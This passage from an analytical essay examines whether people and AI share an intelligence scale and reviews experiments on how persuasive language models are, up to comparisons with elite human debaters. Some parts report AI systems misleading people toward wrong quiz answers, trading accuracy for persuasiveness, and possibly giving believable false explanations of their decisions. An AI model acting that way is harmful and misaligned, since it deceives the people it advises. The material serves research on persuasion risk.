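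The Legg-Hutter score, used in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), does put all possible systems on one formal scale, by averaging an agent's performance across all computable tasks. The average gives more weight to simpler tasks, and a task counts as simpler if a shorter computer program can describe it. The length of that program depends on the programming language, so the score depends on an arbitrary choice. The score can also have little to do with power. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that the AI programs of that time, combined into one agent, would already have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems. Yet nobody would have expected that agent to take over a company.

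### What "ten times smarter" would mean

We can say that one thing is ten times another only if the scale has a true zero. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that measures of intelligence have the same defect. IQ has no true zero, and neither does the Epoch Capabilities Index, a leading measure of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150, only because the index's makers changed the scale. A model that scored ten times as high as GPT-5 on the old scale would not do so on the new one.

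Task length, which METR measures in hours of human work, has a true zero. But Lewis notes that if those hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Speed also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers think 1,000 times faster than people. That doesn't make them 1,000 times as intelligent, just as running twice as fast wouldn't make a footballer twice as good.

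Both of the earlier positions are weaker if humans and AI systems share no common scale. Applying Simonton's curve or the managers' ratings to an AI system requires stating how many standard deviations separate the system from its users. The reply that the system would lie far outside the human range also assumes a measurable gap, since "outside" means further along the same scale. Arguments about a single ability are less affected. Barak and Edelman's comparison with weather forecasts concerns planning, and AlphaGo Zero's record concerns Go, so neither requires a scale of general intelligence.

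### Why an IQ score means something for people

IQ scores are informative because human abilities correlate. People with large vocabularies also tend to have better memories and to be better at picturing a shape from another side. The average correlation between different ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). People who score one standard deviation above the mean on one test therefore average nearly half a standard deviation above the mean on another. Because of these correlations, a 12-minute test can give some indication of how well a manager reasons at work.

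In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, underlies these correlations. Researchers look for such quantities with factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated scores by a few underlying factors. In people, the largest factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the stronger claim that one mental capacity causes it. Tests would also correlate if each drew on a different but overlapping selection of many small mental processes.

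Among people, a single number, g, captures nearly half the variation in test results. This suggests that the psychologist Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, goes too far in holding that intellectual skills correlate poorly even among people. But the results come only from people, and Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's point that test designers leave out tasks beyond human ability. So g may be a poor guide to how abilities are related in anything other than humans.

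### Giving human tests to machines

A test can measure different things in different groups. An arithmetic test in English measures arithmetic in fluent readers, but in people who are still learning English it partly measures reading. Before psychologists compare two groups' scores, they therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in both. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to question i as

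Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait of interest, αᵢ is a baseline for the question and εᵢ is noise. The factor loading, λᵢ, shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Full invariance requires that test takers with the same ξ have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A weaker form requires only that the loadings match.

Researchers gave GPT-4 a 60-question personality questionnaire 100 times and compared the loadings, which measure how strongly each answer is tied to a trait, with published results from 470 people. One question, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring these figures shows that open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to this question but only about 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers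 also had to drop 18 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

A model's average scores can look human even when the test isn't working. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", worth 4 points out of 5, to every question. The questionnaire scores half its questions in reverse, so those answers count as 2, and the model's average is 3. That falls within the range of human averages in one reference sample, 2.89 to 3.66.

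One weakness of the GPT-4 comparison is that the 470 people really did differ from one another, whereas 100 runs of one model differ mainly by chance, which could lower the loadings. However, Sühr and colleagues report that *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) created variation in other ways, such as giving a model different personas, and also found no invariance. They add that *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and found that models' scores poorly predicted their performance on related tasks.

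There is less evidence on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2024 study by Wasilewski and Jablonski in which language models scored above the human average. Sühr and colleagues object to treating such scores as evidence of human-like intelligence without checking for invariance, but they checked it only for personality. Their other reasons for doubt apply to ability tests in general. A model may have seen the questions in training, its score can change when someone reorders the answer options, and it does better when the right answer is a common string of text. Until someone demonstrates invariance, a model's IQ score of 130 gives little reason to expect from the model what the same score predicts in a person.

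### Benchmarks that rise together

The best evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that language models' abilities correlate too, and more strongly than people's. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, reasoning and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that model rankings on benchmarks from different categories agree nearly as well (median correlation 0.68) as rankings within a category (0.79).

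An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found no single dominant factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the 2023 study used 29 models and found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest factor, explained 33% of the variation the tests shared.

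Krakauer reports the highest figure, 90%, from 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The result depends partly on the number of tests. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Human tests have an r of about 0.475, so the common factor's share of the variance would be 52% for twelve tests and 58% for five (original arithmetic). The fair human comparison for Krakauer's 90% is therefore about 58%, not 40 to 50%, though the models' common factor is still much stronger.

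### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on these correlations. It combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Lewis gives the formula as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the two are three units apart. A computer estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from all the scores, so the index can compare models that never took the same test. The S-shaped curve is a convention. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data as well and would change the distances between models,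 though not the broad picture.

Under this formula, a model's capability, C, fixes its expected score on every benchmark. A person and a model with the same C should therefore do equally well on all of them, which is a form of measurement invariance. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while the best model scored about 0.5%. Yet models were already earning gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which few people could do. No single value of C therefore fits a typical person on both tests.

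### Why the models' common factor need not be the human one

A 2025 model beats a 2021 model at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that this improvement inflates correlations between benchmarks when the data span several years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the common factor, but not most of it.

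The computing power used to train models may help explain why those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks together might measure little besides model size and the amount of training data. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor, which captures this shared performance, and its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning acquired expertise. None of their tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, all of which matter in research on human intelligence.

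Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A small second component distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world because it matches Anthropic's apparent priorities. In that world, a high index score would reveal little about an ability that no developer had trained, such as chairing a town council.

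Krakauer sees signs that models are specialising. On four benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. He acknowledges that the later group has only four models. Range restriction could also explain the fall, because scores near the top of an old benchmark have little room to vary.

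Another of his findings is weaker evidence of underlying specialised abilities than he takes it to be. After he removed the common factor from five benchmarks, their remaining correlations averaged −0.24. But removing a nearly equal-weighted average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, and this alone forces the average correlation to about −1/4 (original arithmetic). It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

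### One model, two scores

Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that gives it tasks and handles its responses. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a basic harness and 95% with one that also keeps notes on the model's earlier attempts.

Both scores would be real, but each would measure the model together with its harness, so a single number for the model's intelligence would hide the difference of 35 percentage points between them. An accountant would also get different results with and without a spreadsheet. For a claim about what an AI system will do in a company or government, the relevant set-up is the one that organization will use.

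A list of machine weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. In Krakauer's data, scores on a benchmark of competition mathematics rose by about 34 percentage points a year on average, so any single current weakness is a poor basis for a long-term forecast. This doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect people to keep some advantages without claiming that any particular one will last.

### Comparing one ability at a time

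*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes treating intelligence as a space of many competencies, in which a crow, a child and a language model each occupy a different region. In the dispute about power, four comparisons would largely serve the purpose of a single intelligence gap.

| Ability | What to compare | Argument it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill | How often people cooperate or change their minds | Whether a machine would handle people better than gifted people do |
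| Planning | Results of decisions after a week, a year and ten years | Barak and Edelman's claim that a better planner's lead shrinks over time |
| Knowledge | Share of questions answered correctly in each subject | Grace's guess that AI would absorb recorded knowledge better than people |
| Speed | Time taken to finish the same work to the same standard | Yudkowsky's claim that faster thinkers would greatly speed up research |

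Direct comparisons of this kind avoid part of the invariance problem. If clients prefer a system's contracts to those of 95% of lawyers, the system is better than most lawyers at drafting contracts, whatever trait explains the result. But the finding covers only contracts, and Sühr and colleagues warn that a model may compare differently with people on other tasks.

Averaging the four results would bring back the single scale and its arbitrary weights. Suppose a system is three standard deviations above a typical manager in knowledge and one below in social skill. Its average is one above, the same as a manager who is one above in both. But that manager would be much better at settling a quarrel between colleagues.

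Yampolskiy argues that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains would be enough. The domains that matter depend on how a system might gain power. Stealing money through computer networks takes technical skill but little charm, whereas winning the trust of a board of directors takes a lot of both.

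## Whether a more intelligent speaker can still be understood

In Simonton's theory, leaders who are far more intelligent than their group lose influence because few people can understand them. The first disagreement about applying this to advanced AI is whether a far more intelligent machine would have the same problem.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that people and machines do share a scale, and that a machine is 10 standard deviations (SDs) above the average of the group it addresses. Practically nobody in the group could challenge it, so in Simonton's Model 3 its influence is simply the share of people who can follow it:

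influence ≈ 1 − Φ(10 − c)

Here c is the comprehension limit, and Φ(10 − c) is the share of the group too far below the machine to follow it. The table gives the results for several limits (original arithmetic).

| Comprehension limit c | Machine's influence |
|---|---|
| 1 SD | About 0 |
| 8 SDs | 0.02 |
| 9 SDs | 0.16 |
| 10 SDs | 0.50 |
| 11 SDs | 0.84 |
| 12 SDs | 0.98 |

With Simonton's own limit of one SD, about one person in nine billion billion could understand the machine, while nearly everyone could with a limit of 12 SDs. The formula therefore predicts either that people would ignore the machine or that almost all of them would follow it, depending on the limit, which nobody has measured.

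A limit of 12 SDs makes little sense for a speaker who always talks at their own level. It is more plausible for one who adapts to the listener, which Simonton assumes leaders do not do. A manager who simplifies a speech must choose one level for the whole room. With a limit of one SD, the best level reaches 38% of an average group by the Model 2 formula. A chatbot talks to each person separately and can choose a different level for each. If it always chose well, the share of people it reached would approach 100%, even though no listener had become better at following difficult speech.

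That score would still overstate the machine's influence, because Simonton's formula counts everyone who can follow a speaker as influenced.

### Understanding and agreeing

Understanding a conclusion, understanding the reasons for it and being persuaded by either are separate things. A patient can understand the instruction to take a tablet twice a day without understanding the clinical trials behind it, and may or may not take the tablet. Another person may follow every step of an economist's argument for a carbon tax and still oppose the tax.

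The psychologist William McGuire built part of this distinction into a model of persuasion in 1968. A message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in, which McGuire called reception, and then accepts it, which he called yielding:

chance of influence = chance of reception × chance of yielding

More intelligent listeners should understand a message better but be less likely to accept it, because they can think of more objections. The most persuadable listener may therefore be someone of moderate intelligence. In the invented example below, three people hear a technical argument and then a plain version of it.

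| Listener's intelligence | Reception, technical version | Yielding | Influence, technical version | Reception, plain version | Influence, plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The technical version has the most effect on the listener of middle intelligence. The plain version has the most effect on the least intelligent listener, who could hardly follow the technical one, and makes almost no difference to the most intelligent listener. Simplifying could backfire if listeners felt talked down to, but the least intelligent listener's chance of yielding would have to fall from 0.80 to below 0.27 before the plain version did worse than the technical one.

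Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's reasoning in a 1992 meta-analysis of persuasion experiments. As he predicted, people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. For intelligence the pattern was simpler, with less intelligent people easier to influence than more intelligent ones. This fits McGuire's reasoning if most of the messages were easy enough for nearly everyone to take in.

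In Simonton's model, the least intelligent of a speaker's listeners face the widest gap and are the first to drop out. If they are instead the most easily influenced, comprehension was probably not the main obstacle in these experiments. But researchers usually write the messages in such experiments for ordinary readers, so the results don't show what happens when a speaker has something difficult to convey.

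A later experiment with AI found a similar pattern, though for knowledge rather than intelligence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. Knowledge gave listeners only a little protection, as the AI systems were more persuasive than the humans by 7.0 percentage points among listeners who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

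### Making difficult text easier

The claim that a machine can adapt its language can be tested directly, at least for today's systems. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini models to rewrite 31 passages from biomedical papers, legal texts, financial writing and other sources, aiming to make each passage easier without losing its content. One model rewrote the text, a second rated how readable the result was, and a third split the original into separate claims and looked for each one in the new version. The system then revised its own instructions over 824 rounds.

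The researchers recruited 4,563 adults and excluded anyone who had studied the subject of the passages. Participants read the original text, the simplified text or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each passage. Those with the original got 44.3% of the answers right, and those with the simplified version got 48.2%. The gain was about the same when participants could not look back at the text.

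Machine simplification raised the share of correct answers most for biomedical papers, by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. It tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original had answered correctly, and on one biomedical question the share of correct answers rose by 38 points. Its usefulness across a wide intelligence gap would depend on helping most where the original is hardest, as it did here.

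But the overall gain is small. Each question had five options, so a person who understood nothing would get 20% right by guessing. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share of answers people knew rose from about 30% to 35% (original arithmetic). More than half of the answers were still wrong after a machine had rewritten the text for the purpose.

Some of the remaining errors may have come from haste. In a pilot study, Guidroz and colleagues noticed that many participants wrote answers too short to be useful, and suspected that people on survey platforms have a reason to hurry. Participants also could not ask what a sentence meant, and the rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now several generations old. A current system that answered questions and checked the reader's understanding might do much better.

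The experiment did not test the harder case of explaining ideas that no person has ever understood. Human specialists wrote the original passages, so some people already understood everything in them. A machine 10 SDs above its listeners might have ideas that are new to everyone, and a good record of simplifying medical papers is only weak evidence that it could explain those.

Participants who read the simplified text also found the task easier and felt more confident in their answers, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. A feeling of understanding can make people more willing to accept what they read, whether or not they have understood it.

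### Fitting the message to the person

A speaker can also adapt the content of an argument to each listener, for example by stressing jobs to one and health to another. If this made arguments much more persuasive, an AI system that knew its listeners well would have an advantage few human leaders could match.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

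GPT-4 with this information was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without it, raising the odds that a participant would end up closer to their opponent's side by 81.2%. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Giving human opponents the same information did not make them detectably more persuasive.

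This comparison between GPT-4 and people cannot prove that personalisation works, although many readers took it as proof. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the personal facts to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that figure to a calculation error and replaced it with P = 0.07. The personal facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. With only 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, the study cannot distinguish a large benefit from none.

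A much larger set of experiments found that personalisation made language models only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported on 76,977 British adults who talked with language models about political issues. The researchers tried three forms of personalisation. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and used personal data to choose the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

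Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times as much. Two techniques that rely on psychological insight did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which political campaigners developed for long, sympathetic conversations.

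These results are compatible with the corrected figures from Salvi and colleagues, whose wide interval includes a benefit too small to detect with 900 participants. Smaller studies of written messages have had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised the least, so a speaker that misjudges its audience can do worse than one that doesn't try to adapt.

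*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies give every reader the same message, so they don't test tailoring. A small benefit from tailoring to six demographic facts is also weak evidence of how much a system would gain from having read a person's messages for ten years.

A model without any personal data can still adapt during a conversation by answering the objection a person has just made. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Part of this gain probably comes from the extra time and information, but some may come from adapting to the person's replies, which the comparisons of personal data don't measure.

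### Whether people were moved by what they understood

It is doubtful that facts and evidence succeeded because listeners followed the arguments and found them good. When instructed to provide information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in a conversation of that length a new claim would arrive about every 20 seconds (original arithmetic). Few people could check claims at that rate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate.

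The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words, while the AI systems' averaged 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human reply length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over coached debaters disappeared. If the longer replies had exceeded what listeners could absorb, shortening them should have made them more persuasive. Either the listeners understood most of the material, or the amount of it persuaded them even though they didn't follow it all.

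In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as people, even though its arguments scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. The texts also differed in other ways, including GPT-4's heavier use of logic, so content may have mattered more than readability.

People may like a speaker more without being more likely to do what it asks. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of an AI system that asked for charitable donations. The changes affected how much people trusted the system and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently affect whether they donated.

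Simonton's comprehension limit therefore applies to influence that depends on the listener following the speaker's reasoning. The experiments suggest that a current AI system can also change minds when listeners probably follow only part of its reasoning.

### Explanations that no one could follow

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the strongest claim that intelligence creates a barrier to understanding. It argues that for some of an advanced system's decisions, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

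His example is a system that approves or rejects mortgages by weighing 100 facts about each applicant. A full account would list every fact and every weight in the network, and the applicant would learn nothing useful from it. The system could instead name the two most important facts. But the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same holds at any length, so some information has no shorter version that preserves all of it. If an explanation is a compressed account of a decision, some decisions have no short and complete explanation.

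The compression result is mathematically sound, but it sets a very high standard for explanation by requiring a complete account. An engineer can explain why a bridge collapsed without describing every bolt. A rejected applicant may need to know only that an extra £5,000 of income would have changed the decision, which can be true even though it leaves out most of the calculation. Some complete accounts must be long, but people may still be able to understand the parts they need.

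Yampolskiy also predicts that people will be unable to understand any idea that requires an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high, and he expects the practical limit to be much lower. He cites Hollingworth for the idea that people can explain things only within a certain "communication range", but Hollingworth's evidence from twelve children cannot establish such a limit. Yampolskiy grants that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than creating it, but thinks that some ideas could be too hard for even the cleverest person to understand.

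Barak and Edelman draw a more hopeful conclusion from that same difference. In computer science, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. They argue that a complex system could therefore explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker. Their human example is quantum mechanics. It took thousands of years to discover, but universities now teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

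Quantum mechanics shows that ordinary people can learn ideas that only exceptional people could discover. But this took decades of textbooks and teaching, and physics students are not typical of the public. A voter or board member with an afternoon to assess an AI system's proposal would be in a weaker position than those students.

Chess illustrates both arguments. Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligent program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But if the opponent had three possible replies at each turn, the full demonstration would contain 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play (original arithmetic). A person could check any one of them but would never finish checking them all. Barak and Edelman also cite a queen sacrifice as an example of a strategy with no compact explanation. They observe that chess experts puzzled by a program's move often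 understand its purpose by the end of the game.

In business and politics, people may understand a decision too late. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser, which can explain that selling a product at a loss will raise market share, with an AI chief executive whose ten-year strategy people would have to follow blindly. They doubt that boards would do so. Their argument about checking is therefore weakest for long-term strategy, which they consider hard to judge in advance. An AI's influence on such strategy would depend on whether people trusted it without understanding its reasons.

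Yampolskiy's barrier, if it exists, limits what people can know about a machine more than it limits the machine's influence over them. He warns that an advanced system could tailor explanations to particular people's mental capacity and invent believable false ones. A rejected applicant who is told that the problem was a low income can fully understand that explanation, accept it and act on it, even if the decision was based on something else.

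## Whether AI persuasion grows with capability

Simonton's theory predicts that influence rises with a speaker's intelligence, peaks and then falls. Researchers can't raise a manager's intelligence to test this, but they can give the same persuasive task to weaker and stronger language models and measure how much each one changes people's opinions.

Most of these experiments report effects in percentage points. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference between the average rating of people who met a persuader and that of a control group who didn't. If the control group averages 50 and the other group averages 60, the effect is 10 points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them could have moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so the effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. When the outcome is an action,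 such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 points means that 10 more people in every 100 took it.

### Single messages from models of different sizes

For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 25,982 American adults in spring 2024. Participants gave their opinion on a policy, such as abolishing the electoral college, after reading either one message of about 200 words or no message. Researchers wrote some of the messages and 24 language models wrote the rest.

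Twenty-two of these models were open, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave all 22 the same training in following instructions, so that differences in later training would not hide the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading commercial models at the time.

A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points, and the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. A tenfold increase in size therefore added about 2.9 points (original arithmetic). Returns diminish because growing from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion adds only as much as growing from one billion to 10 billion.

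A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better than this steady rise. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the steady rise implies a difference of 5.8 points (original arithmetic). The forecast of a ceiling therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe their comparison of curves as exploratory. They also had to assume a size for the two commercial models, whose developers do not disclose it.

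The better evidence for a ceiling is that model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion once the researchers adjusted for a score of whether messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The commercial models already had full marks, so they could not become more persuasive by raising this score. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. Much of the growth in persuasion with size may simply reflect the smallest models' failure to write a coherent argument.

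### Conversations with larger and better-trained models

A conversation gives a capable model more to do than a single message does. In the experiments on 76,977 British adults that the journal *Science* later published, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models whose training had used very different amounts of computing power, or compute. Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase:

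gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in compute)

A hundredfold increase in compute is two tenfold steps, so it would add about 3.2 points, with a range of roughly 2.1 to 4.3 given the uncertainty in the slope (original arithmetic). The average set-up in these experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points, so this increase would raise the effect to about 12.6. Doubling the effect by scale alone would take roughly 800,000 times the compute, if the trend held that far.

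The rise was clearest among open models that had all received the same chat training, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that commercial developers had trained in their own ways, the rise was only 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes both no growth and growth as fast as the open models'. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although those two models are probably much larger.

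Two larger models had less influence than a smaller one. A comprehension limit is unlikely to be the reason, because two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed just as much in influence. The two versions differed in their post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. The table compares the sizes of the effects.

| Change | Points added |
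|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the compute | 3.19 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

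In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that developers can tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive ones. However, the program that picked the small model's replies was built on GPT-4o, so the result shows only that the model writing the text needn't be very capable.

Later comparisons also find that newer generations of models are more persuasive, but that persuasiveness doesn't closely track general ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found no clear difference between older models and advertisements. Of four models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, with Gemini 2.5 Flash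 and GPT-4.1 in between. Grok 4 ranked below GPT-4.1 even though it did much better on standard tests of mathematics and science.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics in which general capability correlated strongly with persuasive success. Weaker models were also more likely to harden the opinion they were arguing against.

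In tests so far, more capable models tend to persuade at least as well as weaker ones, and the exceptions have more to do with how developers trained the models than with how capable they are. None of these results resembles the downturn in Simonton's curve. But the newest models tested are from early 2026, and they are not known to be so far beyond their listeners that nobody could follow them.

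### Models against paid human persuaders

Crowd workers who gain nothing by persuading anyone are a weak benchmark for AI persuasion, so two groups of researchers paid their human persuaders for success. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, also cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted during it with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who earned money by getting them to choose a particular answer. That answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

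Quiz takers got 70.2% of the questions right on their own. Their accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for a wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. Claude was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, misled quiz takers more often than the human persuaders had, but its overall lead over them was too small to rule out chance.

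Claude's advantage also shrank over the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers went along with Claude 13 percentage points more often than with a human, but the lead fell by about a point per question, to about four points by the tenth (original arithmetic). The decline occurred mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after they had stayed confident in a right answer it argued against, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. A model can apparently lose influence when people find it unreliable, even if they understand everything it tells them.

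In a 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues set a much higher standard for the human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours, and the best persuader could win £1,000. The other human persuaders included the winners of a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

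| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which was within the range of chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

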